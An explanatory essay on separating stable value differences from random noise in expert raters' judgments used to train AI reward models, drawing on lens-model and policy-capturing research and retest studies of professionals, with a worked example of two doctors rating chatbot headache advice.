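# Telling value disagreement from noise among expert raters in AI training

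## Why disagreement among expert raters has to be explained before it is used

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on human judgments of their answers. For questions about medicine, law or engineering, they hire expert raters, people with professional training who score or compare model outputs for training or evaluation. Expert raters often disagree about the same output. Part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them, including differences over what a good answer should do. Part of it is random, because the same doctor would have scored the same answer differently on another day. The two kinds of disagreement need different treatment, but they look alike in the data that developers usually collect.

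### How ratings enter training

The simplest rating is a score, say from 1 to 5, for a single answer. In a pairwise comparison the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 such comparisons. Its raters chose among six grades, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also say that neither answer was valid.

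A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria, such as whether an answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Experts often write the criteria and leave the checking to a model. For example, physicians wrote the criteria used to test *Health-SCORE* (2026), a method for training health models, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only checks whether an answer meets them.

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers use the ratings they have collected to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good an output is. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. A rubric can replace the learned reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward combines several weighted criteria, and a task with one checkable solution, such as a sum, is the special case of a single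 criterion with weight one. Experts matter most on tasks whose answers cannot be checked this way, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to those tasks.

Demand for experts to train AI has grown fast. Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Handshake, a job site that moved into the same business, now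 has annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $5–10 million a year earlier, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

Rating replies also requires interpreting the prompt. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Two careful raters can disagree about what the user wants before either has rated a reply.

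When several raters judge the same item, the developer needs an aggregation rule, which is a rule for combining their judgments into one training signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, point out that majority vote is standard in reward modelling. Majority voting discards the dissenting labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, list other practices: the raters discuss each case, an extra rater breaks the tie, or the team sets aside the items with the most disagreement as too hard.

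In NVIDIA's procedure, three to five people compare each pair of answers, and the team keeps the three ratings that are closest together. If even those three differ by more than two points, the team discards the pair; otherwise it averages the ratings and rounds the result. Wang and colleagues explain that a large spread suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. These are very different problems, but the team discards the pair in both cases.

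Even with rubrics, experts can disagree about which criteria to include, how much weight to give each, and whether a given answer meets them. OpenAI gives a similar caveat about CoVal, a set of rubrics drawn from members of the public, noting that different aggregation choices lead to different rubrics and scores.

### Two doctors

Suppose two doctors, Abara and Brandt, score six chatbot answers to people with a bad headache, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They agree on only two of the six. A week later, when they no longer remember their scores, they rate the same answers again. This example has two versions, one in which each doctor's scores are unsteady from one week to the next and one in which they are steady.

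| Answer | Abara, week 1 | Brandt, week 1 | Abara, week 2, unsteady | Brandt, week 2, unsteady | Abara, week 2, steady | Brandt, week 2, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the unsteady version, each doctor repeats only one of her scores, the 1 she gave answer 6, which recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. All her other scores change, and she couldn't say why. In the steady version, both doctors repeat every score and can defend it. Abara gives higher scores to answers 1 and 5, which tell the person to see a doctor, because she thinks one missed brain haemorrhage is worse than a great many wasted appointments. Brandt prefers answers 2 and 4, which explain how to manage the headache at home, because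 she thinks needless appointments frighten people and take time from patients who are ill.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' ratings of the same items match. In week one it is equally low in both versions. Self-agreement, also called test-retest or intra-rater reliability, is how closely a rater's ratings match when she rates the same items again. It is poor in the unsteady version and perfect in the steady one. Noise is the variation in a rater's judgments of the same item that does not recur when she rates it again, so the gaps between the unsteady doctors are noise. A gap between doctors that does recur is a stable difference, whatever its cause.

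A value difference is a stable difference that comes from what the raters consider good or important. Abara and Brandt have one in the steady version above, but the same scores could have had another cause. Brandt might have been using an outdated guideline about which headaches are dangerous, or she might have read "helpful" in the instructions as "saves the user a trip". In either case, she would still repeat her scores next week and defend them. Raters can also differ in level, meaning that one scores higher on everything, but Abara and Brandt both average just under 3.2.

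The week-one scores are the same in both versions, so a developer who collects only one rating per doctor and answer cannot calculate from them which version is true. Knowing something about the answers helps a bit. In week one Abara scored above Brandt on exactly the answers that recommend an appointment, which looks like conviction. But four disagreements are very few. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each, they would line up with this feature one time in eight, and anyone who also tried length, tone and layout would probably find something that fits. The inference gets a good deal stronger with hundreds of answers. Policy capturing, which regresses many of a person's judgments on features of the items, relies on this kind of inference.

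### What the agreement statistics measure

Developers usually sum up disagreement in one number. The percentage of identical ratings is the easiest to compute, but it can mislead badly. If two doctors each mark 90% of answers wrong at random, without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports a real case. A weak model's answers were mostly incorrect, and the physicians' raw agreement on them was high, but their agreement corrected for chance was lower. Kraus and Kroll therefore advise against raw percentages. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters who all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters don't see every item.

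Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the answers at random. It is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In week one, the squared gap between Abara's and Brandt's scores for the same answer averages 2.67. The squared gap between two scores drawn at random from all twelve averages 3.94. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second, or 0.32.

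The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The ICC would be 1 if ratings varied only because some answers are better than others. For the two doctors it is about 0.3, depending slightly on the formula.

The other 70% is a remainder that includes both noise and Brandt's considered view of needless appointments. A low ICC also doesn't necessarily mean that the raters disagree much. If all six answers had been about equally good, there would have been little real variance to find, and the ICC would have fallen even if the doctors judged exactly as they do now. Applying alpha to each doctor's own ratings from the two weeks does separate the versions. In the unsteady version, Abara agrees with herself at 0.36 and Brandt at 0.35, hardly better than they agree with each other. In the steady version, both reach 1.

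High agreement values also need careful reading. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their comparisons, but they measured it after removing the outlying ratings and the most contested pairs. Keeping the three closest ratings out of five will raise agreement among any raters. Zhang and colleagues computed 0.389 for the unfiltered ratings of an earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2, though filtering may not explain the whole gap because HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately.

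More data of the same kind does not help much. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, so few physicians can have been generally strict or lenient. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes noise and stable differences in how two physicians see a case. It also includes real differences between answers, because the statistical model had no term for the individual answer.

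Borgohain and Mariathas accept that they cannot separate the stable part of the disagreement from the noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. Yet their conclusion attributes the disagreement largely to "pattern noise", although the data support neither that conclusion nor its opposite. The term comes from *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, and covers a judge's own reactions to particular cases, which may well be stable.

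Physicians disagreed more often when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous. They split on 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical. This may be because doctors fill gaps in the prompt by imagining different patients. We don't know whether the same doctor would imagine the same patient a week later.

### The two errors and what they cost

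A developer who treats a value difference as noise removes one side's view from the training data. Suppose five doctors compare answer 1, which recommends an appointment, with answer 2, which does not, and the developer combines their ratings using NVIDIA's procedure. Negative numbers favour answer 1. Three doctors think like Abara and give −2, −2 and −1, while two think like Brandt and give +2 each. The procedure keeps only the first three ratings, averages them and rounds to −2. The reward model then learns that recommending the appointment is better, with no sign that two doctors disagreed. If all five had shared Abara's view and two had given +2 by mistake, the same procedure would have correctly removed the errors.

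Since the difference is stable, the same side loses on every similar question. Hiring more doctors in the same proportions only makes the majority more certain to win. Users then get one school of medical opinion as though it were the profession's consensus, although it prevailed because of the mix of doctors the recruiter happened to find.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens routinely. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. Reward models trained in the standard ways favoured one answer about as decisively on the contested pairs as on those where raters agreed. They attribute most of the disagreement to individual taste, with over 75% of it involving matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. That attribution is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on researchers reading the contested pairs and finding sensible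 reasons for the split. A reader of Abara's and Brandt's week-one scores would find a sensible reason in the unsteady version too.

Forcing raters to agree can do similar damage before their ratings are aggregated. Kraus and Kroll describe a research team at UCLA that classified television programmes by violence and worked hard for high agreement. The team ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll suggest asking what kind of task it is. Disagreement about how often a name occurs is noise because the count has one right answer, while disagreement about whether language is sexist deserves to be kept because raters draw on their beliefs. This is a sensible starting point, but they acknowledge that subjective tasks contain noise as well. Abara and Brandt do the same task in both versions.

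The opposite error is to treat noise as values, which trains a model on random variation. Suppose the unsteady version is the true one, and a developer who wants to respect both doctors builds a reward model for each. Abara's model learns from the week-one scores to favour appointments, and Brandt's learns to favour home care. Each would have learned the reverse from the week-two scores. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards whatever its reward model favours, so users can choose between two medical outlooks that neither doctor holds. The developer also gives up the main benefit of having several raters. If their errors are independent, averaging *n* ratings cuts the variance due to noise to 1/*n* of what it was, and splitting the ratings by doctor loses this reduction.

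## The lens model: separating what an expert weighs from how steadily she applies it

In week one, Abara scored above Brandt on exactly the answers that recommended an appointment, which is one clue to why the two doctors disagreed. With hundreds of scored answers instead of six, a developer can estimate how strongly each doctor's scores depend on features like that one, and how much of the scores those features don't explain. Psychologists have made such estimates for clinicians, judges and managers since the 1950s. They call the features cues, and the way a person weighs and combines them her judgment policy (unrelated to a "policy" in reinforcement learning). Their framework, the lens model, relates a judgment and the thing judged to the same cues.

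### From perception to clinical judgment

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to explain perception. For example, people judge distance indirectly, from cues such as haze and apparent size. Each cue is unreliable, but the cues can partly substitute for one another. In Brunswik's diagram, lines spread from the real distance to the cues and then converge on the person's estimate, like light passing through a lens.

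His student Kenneth Hammond applied the diagram to clinicians in 1955 (reviewed in Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). Ten clinicians had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond used multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of features that best fits a set of numbers, to predict each clinician's estimates from features of the responses. He fitted the weights on 39 patients and tested them on the other 39, where the predictions had a median correlation of 0.85 with the clinicians' estimates. The patients had also taken an IQ test, so Hammond could see that some clinicians relied on features that did not indicate intelligence, while others ignored useful ones.

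A regression whose predictions correlate 0.85 with clinicians' judgments may still not describe how they think. Hoffman (1960) made this argument in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, taking the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Aragonite and calcite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. Similarly, a regression can predict a judgment accurately without describing the thinking behind it. Two equations that look quite different can even make identical predictions, as X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) do for positive numbers. This limit is acceptable for a developer, who needs to know which features move a doctor's scores, and how reliably, more than she needs to know what the doctor is thinking.

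### Capturing a judgment policy

Researchers call Hammond's method policy capturing. In a recollection published by the Brunswik Society (2022), Joe Ward traced the name to conversations with two colleagues at a US Air Force personnel laboratory, though he acknowledged that others may have used it earlier.

Dhami and Mumpower illustrate the method with a study of bail decisions by 81 British judges. To choose the cues, the researchers read the literature and the legal guidelines, interviewed judges and watched bail hearings. They settled on nine, including the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's community ties. They then built 41 hypothetical cases in which the cues varied while other details stayed the same. Each judge decided every case by granting bail, granting it with conditions or ordering custody, and afterwards ranked the cues by importance. The researchers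 used seven duplicate cases to check whether judges repeated their own decisions, and held back another seven to test the fitted models. In studies of this kind, researchers fit a separate model for each judge, usually a regression that predicts the judge's decisions from the cues.

The same steps would work for the headache answers. Suppose the cues are whether an answer advises seeing a doctor, whether it explains home care and whether it lists warning signs. Each appears in half of the answers, independently of the others. Abara and Brandt each score a few hundred answers, and the regressions come out like this:

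Abara's score = 1.6 + 1.5 (advises a doctor) + 0.5 (explains home care) + 0.9 (lists warning signs)

Brandt's score = 1.6 + 0.5 (advises a doctor) + 1.5 (explains home care) + 0.9 (lists warning signs)

Advice to see a doctor adds 1.5 points to Abara's score if the other two features stay the same, but only 0.5 to Brandt's. They give the same weight to warning signs. If one of them scored everything higher, the difference would appear in the constant, which is 1.6 for both.

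Features of real answers can be correlated. Answers that advise seeing a doctor may also be longer, which makes it hard to tell from a regression which of the two features a rater responds to. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases from the environment they meant to generalise to, with its natural correlations, but most built artificial cases instead. Artificial cases make it easier to estimate each feature's weight separately, but give less assurance that the weights hold for real cases. A developer could combine the two approaches by sampling real answers and editing some of them to change one feature at a time.

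Correlations between cues also affect which kind of weight to use. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) describes an experiment that captured the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation between the cues. Raw weights, measured in points of score as in the equations above, did not change significantly, but standardised weights, which also depend on how much the cues and scores vary, did. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to compare raw weights when doctors have rated different batches of answers. Hoffman preferred what he called relative weights. He multiplied each cue's standardised weight by its correlation with the judgments and divided the product by the squared multiple correlation, so that the weights add up to one and show how a judge divides her emphasis. Because relative weights depend on how the cues correlate, they are safest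 for comparing raters who have seen the same items.

The number of cases also matters a good deal. The bail study has 27 cases after setting aside the duplicates and the held-back cases. With nine cues and 27 cases, a linear regression will on average account for about a third of the variance in decisions made by rolling dice. Testing the regression on held-back cases reveals this false fit. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which 16 managers of insurance agencies judged 200 job applicants on 66 cues. The correlation between the captured policies and the managers' judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 on cases not used in the fitting.

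### The lens model equation

Some judgments can be checked against an outside criterion, as the inkblot estimates were against IQ scores. The lens model then uses two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the judgments and one to predict the criterion. The judgments and the criterion are both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each judgment, like each value of the criterion, is the sum of a prediction from the cues and a residual, which is whatever the prediction missed.

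The correlation between judgments and criterion is the average product of these two sums. Multiplying them out gives four pieces: prediction times prediction, residual times residual, and two that mix a prediction with a residual. Least-squares regression always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue, and hence with any weighted sum of the cues, so the two mixed pieces average zero. The other two make up the lens model equation:

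r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **r**, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- **Re** is the multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- **Rs** is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. It measures how closely the person's judgments follow her own captured policy.
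- **G** is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the person weighs the cues as the world does, though she can also reach a high G with the wrong weights if the cues are strongly correlated.
- **C** is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is above zero when the person's judgments reflect something real that the regressions missed.

The square roots appear because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. On this scale, the predictions have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the square roots are the standard deviations of the residuals. Ledyard Tucker published the equation in this form in 1964, simplifying a version by Hammond and his colleagues. Because the equation uses only correlations, it doesn't reflect differences in level. Doherty and colleagues point to a later extension that includes them.

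*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, combines five decades of results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. Each person made about 88 judgments on average, but a few very long studies raise that figure, and the middle half of the tasks ranged from 25 to 91. Mean achievement was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Rs at 0.80, Re at 0.79 and C at 0.05. The journal version (2008) has a slightly different sample of 249 tasks from 86 papers, and Dhami and Mumpower give its mean achievement as 0.56.

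Experts were no more accurate than novices in the 2007 data. Their judgments followed their captured policies slightly more closely, with an Rs of 0.83 against 0.79, but this difference was significant only after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks. C differed more, averaging 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. This suggests that experts benefited from information, or combinations of information, that the researchers had left out of their regressions. C was also higher in tasks where people had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than in tasks where they were given the cue values (0.03). Doctors who rate chatbot answers are experts and have to find the cues themselves, so a regression on a short list of features will probably miss more of their policies than these averages suggest.

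### Putting a second expert in place of the criterion

Most ratings of chatbot answers have no outside criterion. Hammond met the same difficulty in his 1955 paper, where a medic and a psychologist judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia and he had no record of how they did respond. He compared the regression models of the two clinicians with each other. The equation allows the same substitution. Put a second expert's judgments where the criterion was, and the derivation goes through unchanged:

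r = G·R1·R2 + C·√(1 − R1²)·√(1 − R2²)

Here r is the agreement between the two experts, and G is the similarity of their captured policies. R1 and R2 measure how closely each expert's judgments follow her own policy. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies of this kind, so their mean G measures how well people's policies match the facts, not how well they match a colleague's policy. Their mean Rs of 0.80 is still a reasonable starting value for R1 or R2.

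Suppose Abara and Brandt weigh the cues identically, each has an R of 0.80, and C is zero. Their agreement is 1 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. Now suppose they have the different weights in the equations above, which give a G of 0.70, but each follows her policy very closely, with an R of 0.95. Their agreement is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.63. A developer who looks only at the correlation would see almost no difference between the two cases. But if both doctors followed their captured policies perfectly, agreement would rise to 1 where the weights are identical and only to 0.70 where they differ.

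Hammond built a theory of disputes on this distinction. In 1965 he proposed that people who want the same outcome can still keep disagreeing because they use the cues differently or unsteadily. He called this cognitive conflict. In the standard experiment, a researcher trains two people to rely on different cues and then gives them new cases to judge. Each gives a judgment, they talk until they agree on an answer, and each then privately gives a revised judgment.

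Berndt Brehmer reviewed these experiments in 1976. The two people's policies converged, but their judgments still disagreed almost as much as before. Each person gave up her old weights faster than she took on new ones, and her judgments became less consistent in the meantime. In the equation, G rose while R1 and R2 fell. Doherty and colleagues quote Brehmer's conclusion that inconsistency is what keeps people from reaching lasting agreement. He added that people who can find no system in an opponent's judgments tend to suspect bad motives.

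This may not carry over to doctors rating chatbots. Brehmer's participants had usually learned their policies in the laboratory shortly before, and they often saw the correct answer after each case, so they were adapting to the task as well as to each other. When they worked without that feedback, as expert raters usually do, they could compromise and their disagreement fell. Some of the measured inconsistency may also have been learning. If a person changes her weights halfway through a block of cases, one regression over the whole block will fit badly even if she made every judgment deliberately.

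Working professionals can weight criteria differently without knowing it. Doherty and colleagues describe how the US agency that regulates trucking safety found that identical violations drew different fines depending on the region and the investigator. Starting in 2005, facilitators asked investigators from across the country to set fines for the same cases and captured how each one weighted the criteria. The investigators were surprised by how far apart they were and had not known that they weighted criteria such as culpability and past conduct differently. After several rounds of discussion, they agreed on a common formula, which the agency distributed on laptops to all its investigators. The captured weights showed that the differences were systematic, but not whether investigators disagreed about what deserves a heavy fine or had interpreted "culpability" differently.

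### Fit is not self-agreement

In the case where the doctors' weights were identical and R was 0.80, the disagreement may not all be noise, because what a regression fails to explain often includes more than noise. Rs measures only how well a particular equation fits a person's judgments, so a separate measure, self-agreement, is needed to show how well she repeats them.

In an extreme case, a rater can have perfect self-agreement and an Rs of zero. Suppose a doctor gives a 5 to answers that recommend an appointment when the user has described a warning sign, and to answers that don't recommend one when the user hasn't. She gives all other answers a 1. Half of the users describe a warning sign, and half of the answers recommend an appointment, regardless of whether there is a warning sign. A week later she gives every answer the same score again, so her self-agreement is perfect. Yet a linear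 regression on the two cues gives both a weight of zero, and Rs is zero, because recommending an appointment raises her score exactly as often as it lowers it. If the developer adds the product of the two cues as a predictor, the fit becomes perfect.

If a rater scores some answers twice, a developer can divide the variance in her ratings into three parts. If Rs is 0.80, the captured policy explains the square of that, or 64% of the variance. If her first and second ratings of the same answers also correlate at 0.80, and the noise on the two occasions is independent, then 80% of the variance is stable. This correlation isn't squared because the two ratings share only their stable part. The difference between 80% and 64% is the 16% of the variance that is stable but uncaptured, and the remaining 20% is noise.

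Hoffman had data of this sort in 1960. Two of his judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, then did it again several days later. The table shows their results next to the example, with the percentages calculated the same way.

| Rater | Rs | Retest correlation | Captured policy | Stable but uncaptured | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
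| Hoffman's Judge 18 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Hoffman's Judge 15 | 0.948 | 0.876 | about 88% | about 0% | 12% |

For Judge 15, the squared fit was slightly higher than the retest correlation, which can happen by chance in a sample. The linear equation therefore captured practically all the stable variance in this judge's ratings. For Judge 18, the equation missed 17.7% of the stable variance, which is the 15% of total variance shown in the table.

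The literature often conflates how well a model based on the cues fits a rater's judgments with how consistently she judges repeated cases. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann's *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) defines Rs as both the reliability with which a judge reaches the same decision from the same information and the multiple correlation between cues and judgments. Doherty and colleagues use 1 − Rs² to estimate "occasion noise", Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's term for variation in one person's judgment between occasions. For Judge 18 that gives 31%, nearly twice the noise that the repeated ratings show. Hammond and his colleagues had already separated the two measures by 1975, calling the fit of the model "cognitive control" and keeping "consistency" for repeated judgments of identical cases. Inconsistency does limit fit, because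 no equation can predict noise in new ratings. With a retest correlation of 0.80, the highest possible Rs is √0.80, or 0.89. A low Rs could mean an erratic rater or a poor list of cues, and a developer can't tell which without repeated items.

### What the regression leaves out

The part of a doctor's scores that the measured cues don't capture can hide a value difference. Suppose the developer has no cue for how frankly an answer discusses the worst possible diagnosis, and that frankness accounts for 16% of the variance in each doctor's scores. Both doctors weigh the measured cues identically, Rs is 0.80 for each, and 20% of each doctor's variance is noise. If both like frankness, their agreement rises by 0.16, from 0.64 to 0.80. If Abara likes it and Brandt thinks it's cruel, agreement falls by the same amount, to 0.48. G is 1 in both cases, so the difference appears only in C, which is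 0.44 when they share the preference and −0.44 when their preferences are opposed.

For this reason, dropping the second half of the equation, as researchers commonly do, is risky. Doherty and colleagues leave it out of their short account because it is usually small. That fairly describes laboratory tasks in which the experimenter supplies all the cues, but it fits Karelaia and Hogarth's experts less well. If C is clearly above or below zero, the developer has reason to look for a missing cue, and reading the answers with the largest residuals is a sensible place to start.

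A C of zero between two raters is harder to interpret. Independent noise would produce it, but so would a stable dislike of bulleted lists in Abara and of exclamation marks in Brandt, if neither feature were in the regression. The developer can resolve the ambiguity by comparing a doctor with herself, using her second set of ratings in place of the other expert's. Her captured policy is the same both times, so G is about 1, and in the example with two correlations of 0.80 the equation becomes 0.80 = 0.64 + 0.36 × C, which gives a C of 0.44. Noise does not recur, so a positive C here is evidence of something stable in her judgments that the cues don't capture.

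An omitted cue causes a different problem when it correlates with one on the list. If frankness is omitted and frank answers also tend to recommend appointments, a doctor who cares only about frankness will seem to care about appointments. The fit may look excellent, and the developer may see no sign in C that the weight is credited to the wrong cue.

Nonlinear or "configural" use of cues, where the effect of one cue depends on another, also ends up in the residuals unless the regression has a term for it. Experts tend to insist that they judge this way, but the evidence is mixed. Slovic (1969), in *Analyzing the expert judge*, asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors and found substantial configural judgment in both. Hoffman reports the opposite for a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist had described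 his method, including pairs of scores that mattered only when both were extreme. A model with those interactions correlated with his ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. This is stronger evidence against his description of his method than against configural judgment in general, because Hoffman tested only the interactions the psychologist had named. There is good reason to expect some interactions in ratings of chatbot answers, since whether a doctor wants an answer to recommend an appointment surely depends on the symptoms.

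### Stated weights and captured weights

Asking experts what they value would be much easier than inferring it from their ratings. Experts do roughly this when they write the criteria for a rubric and say how much each should count. But an expert's stated weights may not match the ones her ratings imply.

Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the captured weights, while Judge 15's differed noticeably for three of the nine. Yet a linear equation captured Judge 15's ratings almost perfectly, so a judge can evidently apply a policy steadily without being able to describe it. Doherty and colleagues recount a study in which 40 university teachers assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues and also stated their weights. For all 40, the captured weights predicted their decisions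 on new profiles better than the stated weights did, but Doherty and colleagues don't say by how much.

Professional negotiators also did poorly. Hammond and two colleagues had six of the original negotiators, three from each side, re-enact the talks over a bitter 1971 strike at Dow Chemical. Each rated 25 possible contracts that varied on four issues. Their stated weights did not match their captured weights very closely. After years of dealing with their counterparts, they were confident that they understood the other side's policies, but they were wrong.

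John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed comparisons of stated and statistical weights and disputed an influential 1971 conclusion that the two diverge seriously. They cited many newer studies in which the two agreed well. The method of asking also matters. In another experiment that Doherty and colleagues describe, 40 accounting students judged 160 job offers with 19 attributes each. Eleven came back later and tried to pick out their own captured policy from all 40. Seven succeeded, though each had only a 1 in 40 chance of guessing correctly. They were students, and the 11 who returned may have been unusually interested. Still, people may recognise a policy that they could not have written down.

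The disagreement between these studies is partly about what counts as a match. When cues are uncorrelated or positively correlated, very different weights produce nearly the same scores. In John and Edwards's four-cue example, the true weights are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18, yet equal weights give scores that correlate at 0.944 with the true scores. Stated weights can therefore predict an expert's ratings well even if she has little insight into her policy. John and Edwards add that this tolerance disappears when each remaining option is better than the others in some respect and worse in another, because the cues are then negatively correlated. When raters compare two good chatbot answers, one is often safer and the other more useful. Ranking the answers by an expert's stated weights could then produce a different winner from the one she would choose.

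## How consistent experts are with themselves

A captured policy describes what influences a doctor's scores, but only repeated ratings can show how much those scores would change on another day. For decades, psychologists have asked professionals to judge the same cases twice. Their results give AI developers a first guess at how much noise to expect from experts they have not yet retested.

### The same case twice

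In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn reported that when pathologists rated the severity of disease in the same biopsy twice, their two ratings correlated at 0.63. The correlations for Hoffman's two judges were 0.84 and 0.88. If the noise on the two occasions was independent, about 37% of the variance in the pathologists' ratings was noise. That much noise also limits how far colleagues can agree. Two pathologists who weighed the evidence identically, but were each this noisy, would correlate with each other at only about 0.63.

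Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen had seven experienced programmers estimate the effort for 60 tasks over three months, with six of the tasks estimated twice. A programmer's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, yet they correlated at 0.7. This is possible because the correlation depends on how large the gaps between repeated estimates are relative to the differences between tasks. If some tasks take an hour and others take weeks, a programmer's second estimates can be far from her first and still put the tasks in nearly the same order. It is therefore worth reporting the typical gap, in hours or score points, alongside the correlation.

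In the British bail study, Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton found that the judges, too, did not always make the same decision when they saw a case twice.

Ashton (2000) reviewed retest studies of professionals, keeping only those whose task reasonably resembled the professionals' everyday work. The studies clustered in four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Lawyers and engineers, whom AI developers also hire, are largely missing. Average reliability differed between the areas, and the studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". A single figure from this literature is therefore not a safe estimate of how consistent doctors in general are with themselves, let alone doctors who rate chatbot answers.

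Ashton also separated studies that repeat some cases within one session from studies that repeat the whole task days or months later, and found that average reliability differed between the two designs. Kahneman gives a reason to expect this in an interview in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. He says the brain's efficiency fluctuates irregularly, so performance is highly correlated from one moment to the next but much less correlated over longer periods. A doctor who scores an answer twice in one afternoon is equally tired or irritable both times. Her mood affects both scores in the same way, so the developer will mistake its effect for a stable part of her judgment. Repeats within a session therefore tend to understate noise.

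### Steady weights, unsteady judgments

An expert whose ratings of the same cases change over time may still have stable priorities. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983) describes an experiment in which 33 undergraduates rated how acceptable it would be to build each of 50 hypothetical public utility plants and described their strategy for judging them, then did both again two weeks later. The researchers computed the retest reliability of the students' actual ratings, of predictions from a regression fitted to those ratings, and of predictions from the strategies the students had described. On average, the regression's predictions were significantly more reliable than the other two, though students differed a great deal.

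The regression has this advantage because it averages out the noise in individual ratings across all the cases. Suppose the rater from the earlier example, whose retest correlation is 0.80, rates 50 answers that differ on three cues. With three cues, an average of 3/50 of the noise variance remains in the regression's predictions, so noise that makes up 20% of the variance in her ratings shrinks to 1.2% in the predictions. If her policy stays the same, the predictions from the two occasions will correlate at about 0.98.

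The students' weights stayed mostly the same over the two weeks, while their individual ratings varied around what those weights predicted. With enough answers, a developer can therefore learn a good deal about what a doctor cares about, even if the doctor's individual answers are inconsistent. She should be more cautious about replacing the doctor with the equation, because it leaves out any firm views that the cues don't capture, along with the noise.

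Predictions based on raters' descriptions of their strategies were more reliable in the groups that had rated the plants before describing how they did it, so experts should probably rate a batch of answers before they state weights for a rubric.

Hoffman, Slovic and Leonard Rorer's 1968 study supports the same conclusion. Radiologists judged whether gastric ulcers were malignant from signs of the kind visible on X-rays. Slovic reports that a weighted sum of the signs could predict most of the variation in their diagnoses. Noise that changes randomly from one judgment to the next can't be predicted from the signs, so it is unlikely to have caused most of the variation.

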